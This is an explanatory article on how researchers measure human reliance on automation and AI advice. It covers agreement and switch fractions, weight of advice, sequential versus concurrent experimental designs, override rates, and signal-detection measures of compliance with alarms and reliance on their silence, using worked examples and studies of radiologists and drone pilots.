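# Measuring Human Reliance on Automation over Time: Shares, Graded Behaviours and Their Validity

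## What is reliance on automation, and why measure it over many decisions?

Automation means having a machine do work that a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, adds that the machine must work independently. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust and its role in how people use machines, counts as automation any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Smoke detectors, navigation apps and autopilots all qualify, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf.

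Reliance on automation is the behaviour of letting a system's output or action replace one's own judgement or control, as when a driver follows a navigation app's directions. Research on AI advice often uses a narrower definition. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, gives the usual definition as the observable behaviour of following or using the advice. The broader definition also covers someone who goes to sleep because the smoke detector is silent, although the detector has given no advice.

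One practical reason to measure how people use automation is that a better machine does not always produce a better result. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an analysis by Sorkin and Woods of monitoring tasks shared by a person and an automated aid. The threshold at which the aid performed best by itself, with the most detections and the fewest false alarms, was not the threshold at which the person and aid performed best together. Testing the aid alone therefore does not show how the operator's response to it affects the system's performance.

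### Reliance and trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In a sequence they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviours such as reliance, as far as circumstances allow.

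An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not do so because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a person may have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers on AI advice. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, and neither motive requires much trust.

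Attitudes can be poor predictors of behaviour, as a study cited by Lee and See shows. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on complacency, meaning their general readiness to trust automation, and then had them monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. When the system's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 percent of the failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7 percent. Using the scores to identify careless monitors would therefore have picked out the wrong group. However, the questionnaire measured a general disposition, and trust in a particular system may predict behaviour better. Lee and See hold that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not.

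They still object to treating trust as a behaviour, because workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also influence behaviour. A researcher who inferred trust directly from reliance would count the effects of all these as trust. Stated intentions are also distinct from reliance, since what people say they would do with a system is evidence of their intentions, and only observing what they do is evidence of reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared conversational and graphical decision support in industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance" and treated it as a precursor to actual reliance.

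### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for reliance gone wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). By *use* they mean that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on it, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underutilisation of automation. (Their fourth term, *abuse*, concerns designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.)

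The clearest cases of misuse are accidents. Lee and See cite two. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

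False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every thousand checks, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a thousand checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who correctly learns that most of the alarms are false, and stops responding to them, will also miss the real fault.

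Both terms carry a judgement, so they need a standard. Dzindolet and colleagues supply one from the theory of rational choice: disuse is a failure to rely on an aid when relying would bring the greatest gain or the smallest loss, and misuse is reliance when ignoring the aid would do so. (Later research on AI advice mostly speaks of over-reliance, which is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right output.)

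Their own experiments produced both misuse and disuse of much the same aid. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A program they knew as a "contrast detector" also indicated whether a soldier was present. In one experiment, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They erred with a probability of .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments, participants answered before seeing the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly drawn slides. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

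The first result is an error rate over some 200 answers and the second is a single choice about a reward, so comparing them does not show that advice which comes first produces misuse and advice which comes later produces disuse. They do show that a figure for reliance means little without a description of the situation in which people relied. Trust was only part of the explanation. In one of the later experiments, only 23 percent of the participants justified their choice by writing that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

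### Advice, warnings and control

Researchers observe reliance in three kinds of situation, which differ in what the system does and therefore in how the person can respond.

A navigation app, for example, *advises* a driver by proposing a route. The driver can accept or refuse it, ask for alternatives, compare it with a traffic report, or follow it to a familiar road and continue from memory. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people rely on an aid's decision to varying degrees. At the extreme, they adopt it at once. In milder cases, they keep thinking but give it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer other solutions than pilots who received no plan. A record of only the plan each pilot finally chose would not show how many alternatives they had explored.

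When a smoke detector sounds, the people in the house can leave or ignore it, but they can also go and look, open a window, or take out the battery. They act on its silence too, for instance when they go to bed without checking the stove. Research on alarms therefore uses separate terms for these responses. Acting as an alert indicates is compliance, while reliance, in the narrower usage of the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer, is only refraining from action during silence. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), an essay on clinical judgement in nursing, illustrates responses to both alerts and silence in a hospital. One nurse has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts over several weeks and dismisses the next one by reflex. A less experienced colleague puts off reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has not flagged anything. Besides obeying or dismissing an alert, a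 doctor who is unsure whether a prescription is safe can verify it in a drug reference, as Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) describe in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, is a system that *controls*. Leaving it on corresponds to acceptance and switching it off to rejection. Between these extremes, the driver can watch the road closely, hold a foot over the brake, lengthen the distance, or brake once and let the system resume. Similarly, a person who has given an AI agent a task can read each step, correct one, stop the work, or finish it by hand. Such systems often make no separate recommendations to the person, so the only thing to count may be the time the system spends in control.

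### Why one decision says little

Two hypothetical drivers, Ana and Ben, use the same navigation app. Ana accepts every route it proposes. Ben compares each proposal with a live traffic map and accepts about half. This morning the app proposed leaving the motorway early, and both drivers accepted, so their records for that one decision are identical.

Over twenty proposals the difference is plain, because Ana accepts all 20 and Ben about 10. To see how quickly it emerges, suppose an observer has an unlabelled record and thinks it equally likely to be Ana's or Ben's. Ana accepts each proposal with probability 1 and Ben with probability 0.5. A single acceptance raises the probability that the record is Ana's from 50 percent to only 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67 percent. Five acceptances in a row raise it to 32/33, or about 97 percent, because Ben would accept all five with a probability of only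 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. One refusal at any point rules Ana out.

This calculation treats Ben as if he accepted proposals at random, but he accepts them when the traffic map supports them. In a week when every proposal happened to be good, he might accept all ten, and his record would look the same as Ana's. A long record can distinguish them only if it includes some proposals that a careful person would reject.

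The app may also have had no influence on Ben, who may have planned to leave the motorway before he looked at the screen. Raees and Papangelis criticise studies that measure only agreement with an AI, because agreement does not show how, or whether, the advice influenced the person. Recording more decisions of the same kind does not solve this problem. The researcher has to know what the person would have done without the advice.

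Differences between people are large enough to make such records worth collecting. Parasuraman and Riley list them among the reasons the use of automation is hard to predict. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could put each of its three subsystems under manual or automatic control. Some participants favoured manual control and others automatic. Few changed a setting once they had made it, even after a subsystem failed. An hour recorded in automatic mode may therefore look like a great deal of evidence when it reflects one decision, made at the start, that the operator never revisited.

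### Degrees of reliance and levels of automation

Even on the morning when they made the same turn, Ana and Ben relied on the app to different extents. Ana let it replace her judgement, while Ben used it as one of two sources. In their review, Lee and See acknowledge such differences, remarking that automation can combine many modes and that reliance is "often a more graded process". They still treat reliance as either engaging or disengaging the automation, because this two-way division makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss. That is a fair reason, since it is simpler to ask whether someone should have relied on automation if they either did or did not. But the division puts a driver who leaves the cruise control on while watching every car ahead in the same class as one who leaves it on and reads messages.

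Degrees of reliance are easily confused with levels of automation, which also run from little to much, but a level of automation describes the machine, while a degree of reliance describes what a person does with it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which of a system's functions to automate and to what extent. It covers four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

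A system's level of automation does not determine how much its user relies on it. A spelling checker that only suggests corrections has a low level of automation, yet a writer who accepts every suggestion unread relies on it completely. An autopilot has a high level, but a pilot who follows each of its actions on the instruments with a hand near the controls relies on it much less than one who looks away. Where the system lets the user choose the level, as the pasteurisation plant did, choosing automatic control is itself an act of reliance, though it does not show how closely the operator watches afterwards.

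Measures of reliance therefore cover three separate things: how often a person relies on the automation, how that rate changes over time, and how completely the person relies on it each time. Ben accepted 10 of 20 proposals, or 50 percent. The total would be the same if he had accepted 8 of the first ten and 2 of the last ten, or 5 of each. He also checks each route before he takes it, which neither the total nor its change over time would show.

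## How is the share of decisions in which a person relied calculated?

Researchers define both the numerator and the denominator of a reliance rate in different ways. For the numerator, some count every decision in which the person's answer matched the system's, while others count only those in which the person changed an answer to match. For the denominator, some use all decisions, while others use only those in which there was a disagreement to resolve. The rates a researcher can calculate depend on what happened in each trial and what the experiment recorded.

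### Sequential and concurrent trials

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, used the same task in both standard designs. Participants looked at a photograph blurred by noise and decided which of 16 things it showed, such as a chair, a bear or a bicycle. An image classifier gave advice as a grid of the 16 categories, with darker shades for higher probabilities.

In the *sequential* design, the participant chose a category alone and stated a level of confidence. The grid then appeared, and the participant gave a final answer, which could be the same as the first. The researcher therefore had an initial answer, the advice and a final answer for every trial. Psychologists had long used this sequence, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. In the *concurrent* design, the photograph and the grid appeared together and the participant answered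 once, so there was no initial answer.

Tejeda and colleagues note that concurrent advice is common in practice because it simplifies the work and saves time. Most experiments use the sequential design instead, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment in which people received a language model's advice on law school admission questions and numerical estimates, defends the sequential design. It argues that people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can make over-reliance artificially high. But the figure is artificial only if the researcher wants to know about people who try a problem before consulting the AI, such as students checking homework with ChatGPT. The higher figure may be the right one for an office where the advice is on the screen from the start.

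### Agreement and switching

Suppose a person has to decide 100 cases with two possible answers each, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Without advice, the person would be right in 70 cases. The system is right in 80, and its errors are independent of the person's, meaning that it is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. Both are then right in 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6. Because each case has only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong. The person and the system therefore agree in 62 cases before the person sees any advice, and disagree in 38.

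After the person sees the advice, their final answers match it in 85 cases. The agreement fraction is the number of matching final answers divided by all 100 decisions, or 85 percent. If the person never abandoned an answer that matched the system's, they switched to the system's answer in 23 cases, which raised the number of matches from 62 to 85. The switch fraction is 23 percent when dividing by all 100 decisions and 61 percent when dividing by the 38 initial disagreements.

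| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 85 matching final answers / 100 decisions | 85% |
| Switch fraction, all decisions | 23 switches / 100 decisions | 23% |
| Switch fraction, initial disagreements | 23 switches / 38 disagreements | 61% |

If the person sometimes abandons a shared answer, the number of switches equals final agreement minus initial agreement, plus the number of abandoned answers. Four abandoned answers would raise the count in the example from 23 to 27. A sequential experiment records these cases directly, so researchers don't have to assume there were none.

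The switch fraction over all decisions depends partly on how often the system disagrees with the person. If a new system disagreed with the same person in only 20 cases, and the person gave way as readily as before, the switch fraction among disagreements would stay at 61 percent, but the fraction over all decisions would fall from 23 to 12 percent. The fraction among disagreements therefore better describes how a person treats contrary advice, and the fraction over all decisions measures how often the advice changed an answer.

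Published definitions do not always make clear whether a study divided by all decisions or only by initial disagreements, so two papers that report 23 and 61 percent may have observed the same behaviour. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, count switches only among initial disagreements. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, defines the switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their initial answer to match the AI's, which could mean either. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) first calls this measure a percentage of trials, then explains that it includes only cases of disagreement. Raees and Papangelis imply one denominator in their text and give the other in their appendix.

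The gap between the measures can be much wider in real data. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease, with the help of an AI tool. Eight of them checked 40 X-rays each, giving provisional answers before they saw the AI's, which makes 10,560 decisions. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89 percent of the findings. Yet they revised only 70 of their provisional answers, 65 of them towards the AI. Those 65 revisions are 0.6 percent of all decisions and about 5 percent of the initial disagreements. Judged by the agreement fraction alone, these radiologists would seem to have relied heavily on the tool, but they almost never changed their answers because of it.

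### Weight of advice

When the answer is a quantity, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is then the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a person guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, hears an adviser say 60 and settles on 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 sweets between their initial estimate and the advice. The weight they gave the advice is therefore 0.75. As Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out, the formula treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice, which here is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. The weight is 0 if the person keeps their initial estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice.

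If the adviser also says 40, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator, the distance between the first estimate and the advice, is zero. The equivalent in a two-option task is a trial in which the person and the adviser initially agree. If the two options are coded as 0 and 1, the weight is 1 for every switch and 0 for every disagreement in which the person kept their first answer. Its average in the loan example is therefore 23/38, or 0.61, which is the fraction of disagreements in which the person switched.

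The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A final estimate of 65 sweets overshoots the advice and gives 1.25, and a final estimate of 35 moves away from it and gives −0.25. Extreme values are most likely when the initial estimate was already close to the advice. A person who goes from 59 to 62 after hearing 60 gets a weight of 3, although they changed their estimate by only three sweets. If their other two trials have weights of 0 and 0.75, their average is 1.25, even though they overshot the advice in only one trial. Capping the highest weight at 1 lowers the average to 0.58, and the median is 0.75. A study that reports an average therefore has to state how it handled such trials.

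According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the average weight people give to advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) also found that people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. But an average of 0.3 can come from people who always move 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or from people who adopt three pieces of advice in ten and ignore the rest. Himmelstein and Budescu's model therefore gives separate probabilities to declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. In an experiment in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), students estimated the calories in various foods, saw five other people's estimates and then answered again. They left their first estimate unchanged in 52.5 percent of cases, which is a weight of zero, so an average weight describes few of the individual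 decisions.

### Agreement without reliance

The person in the loan example would have scored 62 percent on the agreement fraction without seeing any advice. A more skilled person would score higher. If someone who never looks at the advice is right in 90 of 100 cases and the system is right in 95, the two agree in 86 cases, provided their errors are independent (both are right in 85.5 cases and both are wrong in 0.5). This person would appear to rely on the system slightly more than the person in the loan example, who changed 23 answers because of the advice.

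Initial agreement also depends on the number of options. With 16 categories, as in the photograph task, two wrong answers rarely match. If the person and the system were still right in 70 and 80 cases, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 15 categories, they would initially agree in 56.4 cases instead of 62.

Both calculations assume that the person and the system err independently, which is often unrealistic because a badly blurred photograph is hard for people and classifiers alike. With two options and the same accuracies of 70 and 80, initial agreement could be as low as 50 cases, if the two never erred on the same case, or as high as 90, if the person was also wrong wherever the system was. If initial agreement was 90, a final agreement of 85 would mean that the person had, on balance, moved away from the advice. The researcher therefore cannot work out the baseline from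 the two accuracies alone, and needs to know how people answer the particular cases.

Agreement is also easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. The AI in the X-ray experiment marked only 11 percent of the possible findings as present, and the radiologists' answer form had every finding set to "no" by default. Anyone who submitted the form unchanged, without looking at the X-ray or the AI's answers, would have agreed with the AI on 89 percent of the findings, the same percentage as the radiologists who worked sequentially.

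Papantonis and Belle had 112 participants predict whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year and rate their reliance on the model. In 29 percent of the trials in which participant and model agreed, the rating was below 3 on a 7-point scale. Ratings were much higher in trials where participants had switched than where they had not. Such ratings only report what people believe influenced them, but they also support the researchers' conclusion that switching is a stronger sign of reliance than agreement.

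### Ways to find the baseline

The main advantage of the sequential design is that the initial answer provides a baseline for each decision. However, the sample is smaller because only initial disagreements with the model count. Papantonis and Belle found switch fractions between 34 and 50 percent under four ways of presenting the model's output, but after excluding initial agreements, they could not detect a significant difference between the four.

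People sometimes change their answer because they look again rather than because of the advice. In a task with two options, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the system ends up with the system's answer. To separate second thoughts from reliance, an experiment would need some people to answer twice without seeing any advice in between.

A researcher who does not want to ask for initial answers can use a control group, which decides the same cases without advice. If the control group agrees with the system in 62 percent of cases and the advised group agrees in 85 percent, the advice raised agreement by 23 percentage points. This is the net change for the group, so it could result from people switching to the system's answer in 30 of every 100 cases and away from it in 7. It does not show which people switched or in which cases.

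The X-ray experiment also allowed a comparison that needs no initial answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, which the radiologists could see, and a red triangle appeared beside every finding with a score of 60 percent or more. Findings just below and just above that threshold should be much alike except for the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start identified 20 percent of the findings with scores from 55 to 59 percent, and 48 percent of those with scores from 60 to 65 percent. Radiologists report more findings as the score rises. After adjusting for this, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the threshold, compared with 11 in the sequential group. The comparison captures only the effect of the triangle, since the radiologists saw scores on both sides of the threshold.

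Tejeda and colleagues infer the missing answers with a statistical model. Participants in their concurrent experiment alternated between blocks of 48 photographs with advice and blocks of 16 without. The model uses the unaided trials to estimate each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty, which together give the probability *p* that the person would have classified a given photograph correctly alone. It assumes that people keep their answer when the classifier agrees, and that when it disagrees they switch to its answer with probability *s*, which the model is designed to estimate.

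When the classifier is right, a person can end up with its answer in two ways: by finding it alone, or by getting the case wrong and then switching. The probability of agreement is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. When the classifier is wrong and there are only two options, the probability is (1 − *p*) + *ps*. In the loan example *p* is 0.7, and the system is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, so the expected number of agreements is

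80 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*) + 20 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*) = 62 + 38*s*

Setting this equal to the observed 85 gives *s* = 23/38, or 0.61. This is the switch fraction among disagreements, even though nobody gave an initial answer. In the full model, *p* depends on the photograph, so the model can allow for cases that are hard for both the person and the classifier. *s* may also vary with the person's confidence and with the classifier's confidence and overall accuracy.

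Tejeda and colleagues tested the model by comparing its estimates for 60 people in the concurrent design with the switching they observed among 75 others in the sequential design. In both designs, people took advice more often when they were unsure and the classifier was confident, and more often from more accurate classifiers. The numbers did not match exactly, so the test supports conclusions about when people rely more, but gives weaker support for any particular percentage.

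The inference also requires unaided trials, and it assumes that people approach a photograph in the same way whether or not the grid is beside it. Someone who stops trying when help is available no longer has the *p* that the model estimated from the unaided trials. Later researchers have tried to improve on the approach. Boidot, who tested a new model partly on the same data, thinks the original still needs refinement to explain unexpected results. *Mix and Match* models the population as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using AI assistance, instead of assuming an average decision-maker.

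### Does asking for an initial answer change reliance?

If asking for an initial answer changes how people use advice, the sequential design partly creates the behaviour it measures. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assigning 8 veterinary radiologists to the sequential procedure and 11 to the concurrent one. Final agreement with the AI was 89 percent in the sequential group and 91 percent in the concurrent group. The difference looks small because most findings were plainly absent. Among findings that the AI had flagged, the sequential group reported 65 percent and the concurrent group 71 percent. Most of this difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (65 versus 76 percent), while the rates for critical findings were close (65 versus 67 percent).

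This is probably because people who have committed to an answer are reluctant to reconsider it. The sample was small and the researchers had set a lenient threshold for statistical significance, but the effect was in the same direction as in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which models how people respond to AI assistance, adds that delayed advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

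Research on numerical estimates has found the opposite. In five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who saw the advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had first made an independent estimate. Those who saw it first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and look for other cues, and they adjusted away from it. This applied to advice near the middle of what people generally estimate. When the advice was bad, those who had judged independently were less influenced by it, according to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research. The effect of answering first therefore depends on how good the advice is, even within one line of research.

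The two tasks also let people use the advice in different ways. A radiologist who saw a flag from the start could accept it with one click, while one who had already answered had to go back and undo a diagnosis. Someone estimating a quantity has to produce a number whether the advice comes before or after a first answer, and can adjust from the adviser's figure. This difference may explain the opposite results, but no experiment described here has varied both the type of answer and the order of advice.

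Other studies compare accuracy. In the calorie experiments, the average error was 76.2 when Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked for an initial estimate and 76.0 in a second study when they did not. They take this as a sign that people form their own estimate even when no one asks for it. Tejeda and colleagues also found no evidence that accuracy differed between their two designs. *Thinking Twice* (2026), by contrast, reports that among 130 people solving brain teasers, those who had to try first and could then use ChatGPT did better than both those who had it from the start and those who had no help. Those who tried first also sent ChatGPT more prompts, so in that case answering first led people to use the AI more.

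Equal accuracy does not prove equal reliance. If a change of design leads people to accept four more pieces of advice, two right and two wrong, their accuracy stays the same but their switch fraction rises. The accuracy results are therefore compatible with the shifts in reliance that Fogliato and colleagues and Rader and colleagues found. Because these shifts go in both directions, no standard correction can turn a sequential rate into a concurrent one, and differences between studies that used different designs may reflect the procedure more than the people or the system. Such comparisons are hard to avoid because designs and measures vary widely, as Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) found when they surveyed 83 papers in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*

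### Overrides at work

Software in a hospital or public office can log what the system proposed and what the clinician or official decided. The usual summary of such a log is the override rate, the share of proposals that the person rejected, which would be 15 percent in the loan example. The override rate is 100 percent minus the agreement fraction, so it has the same weakness: nobody recorded what the person thought before the proposal appeared.

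The concurrent half of the X-ray experiment produced a record of this kind. Although this was not routine practice, the radiologists worked for a pet healthcare company that was considering deploying the AI, and the X-rays came from the company's past patients. The 11 radiologists in this group overrode 29 percent of the AI's flags and reported the finding in the other 71 percent. These figures alone do not show how many of the accepted flags made any difference.

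The sequential group provides an estimate of what the concurrent group would have reported unaided. Its members reported 65 percent of the flagged findings, but only about 4 of those percentage points came from revisions in favour of a flag, so they had identified roughly 61 percent before they saw the AI's output. If the concurrent group would have done the same unaided, the AI was responsible for about 10 of that group's 71 percentage points, and the radiologists would have reported the rest anyway. This is a rough estimate from two small groups, but it shows that much of a high acceptance rate can be agreement that would have occurred without the AI.

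The 29 percent of flags that the radiologists overrode are also ambiguous, because the log entry is the same whether a radiologist went back to the image, checked the spot and found nothing, or left the form at "no" without noticing the triangle.

A workplace could obtain a baseline by running a new system for some weeks without showing its proposals to staff. Suppose that two loan offices both have an override rate of 15 percent after the launch, so staff agree with the system in 85 percent of cases. If the hidden proposals matched staff decisions in 62 percent of cases at the first office and 85 percent at the second, the system raised agreement by 23 points at the first and did not change it at the second. This holds only if the cases stay similar. The baseline also becomes less useful over time, because staff who always see a proposal no longer show what they would decide without one.

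## How is reliance measured when a system gives alarms?

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance* with an alert from *reliance* on silence. He used "reliance" more narrowly than is usual in research on advice. Someone who runs outside when a smoke detector sounds is relying on it in the broad sense, but complying with it in Meyer's. Reliance in his sense would be going to bed without checking the stove because the detector is silent. The phrase "reliance on silence" makes it clear that the narrower sense is meant.

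*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that neither term implies trust. Someone may leave the house at every alarm while believing that most alarms are false.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, sorts a system's outputs by whether the danger was real. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives the example of a system that monitors 100 events, 40 of them dangerous.

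| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections |

The system's hit rate is 32/40, or 80 percent, and its false alarm rate is 24/60, or 40 percent. Someone who hears the alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the alarm is true. Here it is 32/56, or 57 percent. The negative predictive value, the chance that silence is correct, is 36/44, or 82 percent.

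Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The resulting false alarms can lead to disuse, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The size of this effect varies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

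The simplest measures of a person's response are two conditional rates. The compliance rate is the share of alarms after which the person acted, and the rate of reliance on silence is the share of silent events in which the person did not act. If someone supervising Schuler's system reports a danger after 43 of the 56 alarms and in 7 of the 44 silent events, the compliance rate is 43/56, or 77 percent, and the rate of reliance on silence is 37/44, or 84 percent.

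Like the agreement fraction, these rates can be well above zero even for a person who ignores the system. Suppose the person, working alone, would detect 70 percent of the dangers and wrongly report a danger in 20 percent of the harmless events. If they ignored the system, they would still report a danger in about 27 of the 56 events with an alarm (0.7 × 32 + 0.2 × 24) and in about 13 of the 44 silent ones. They would therefore score 49 percent on compliance and 71 percent on reliance.

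### Measuring the shift in the response criterion

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, remove this baseline by measuring how far an alert changes a person's *response criterion*, which is the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting a danger. A baggage screener with a low criterion reports anything slightly suspicious, and so has many hits and many false alarms. One with a high criterion has fewer of both. The criterion is

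c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

where both rates are now the person's own. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means that the person tends to say "no danger", and a negative c that they tend to say "danger". The two measures are then

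compliance = c without the system − c after an alert

reliance on silence = c after silence − c without the system

The person in the example might have these rates:

| Situation | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| After an alert | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.77 |
| After silence | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

Without the system, c is −0.5 × (0.52 − 0.84), or 0.16. After an alert, it is −0.5 × (1.28 + 0.25), or −0.77. Compliance is the difference between these two values, 0.93. When the system is silent, c is 0.70, so reliance on silence is 0.70 − 0.16, or 0.54.

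Someone who ignored the system would have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.20 in all three situations, so both scores would be zero. The same person's conditional rates were 49 and 71 percent because real dangers are more common after an alarm than after silence. The criterion avoids this problem by treating dangerous and harmless events separately, but it assumes that the dangers the system detects are no easier for the person to see than the ones it misses.

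The criterion measures how willing a person is to report a danger, but it is a poor measure of how carefully they looked. Sensitivity, or d′, is the usual measure of how well they distinguish danger from safety, and is calculated as z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). In the example, it falls from 1.37 without the system to 1.03 after an alert. The person may have looked less closely after the alert, but the compliance score of 0.93 would not show this.

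Researchers also cannot calculate a person's false alarm rate after an alert if the system never gives a false alarm. If the person reports a danger after every alert, the hit and false alarm rates are both 1 and z is infinite. A common remedy is to assume half an error where there was none. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used this remedy when calculating sensitivity.

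### Observing reliance on silence

When an alarm is silent, a pilot who checks the gauges, finds them normal and does nothing leaves the same record of reports and alarms as a pilot who never looks. Only the second pilot relies on the silence. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at what people do with the attention they should be able to spare while the alarm is silent.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded student pilots' eye movements to measure reliance. Each of the 39 pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects and watched gauges that showed the aircraft's health. There were ten system failures. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one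 failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

The researchers inferred reliance on silence from the share of time pilots spent looking at the gauges when workload was low, taking less looking as a sign of more reliance. They inferred compliance from how long busy pilots took to first look at the gauges after an alert.

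| Alarm | Share of gaze on the gauges | Time to first look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s after the failure |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s after the alert |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s after the alert |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s after the alert |

Pilots whose alarm often missed failures relied on it little, and looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm. They still complied readily when it sounded, turning to the gauges within four seconds. Pilots who got frequent false alarms took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots who had to notice the failure unaided.

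Under high workload, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took about 18 seconds longer to report a failure than those with the perfect alarm, but only 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges. Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining time to pilots checking the gauges to confirm that the alert was true.

When the alarm was silent, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect alarm, which was less expected. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the system in general. However, their alarm also missed one failure in ten, which is a reason to check the gauges when it is silent. The groups were also small, and some of the other differences in gaze were not significant at conventional levels.

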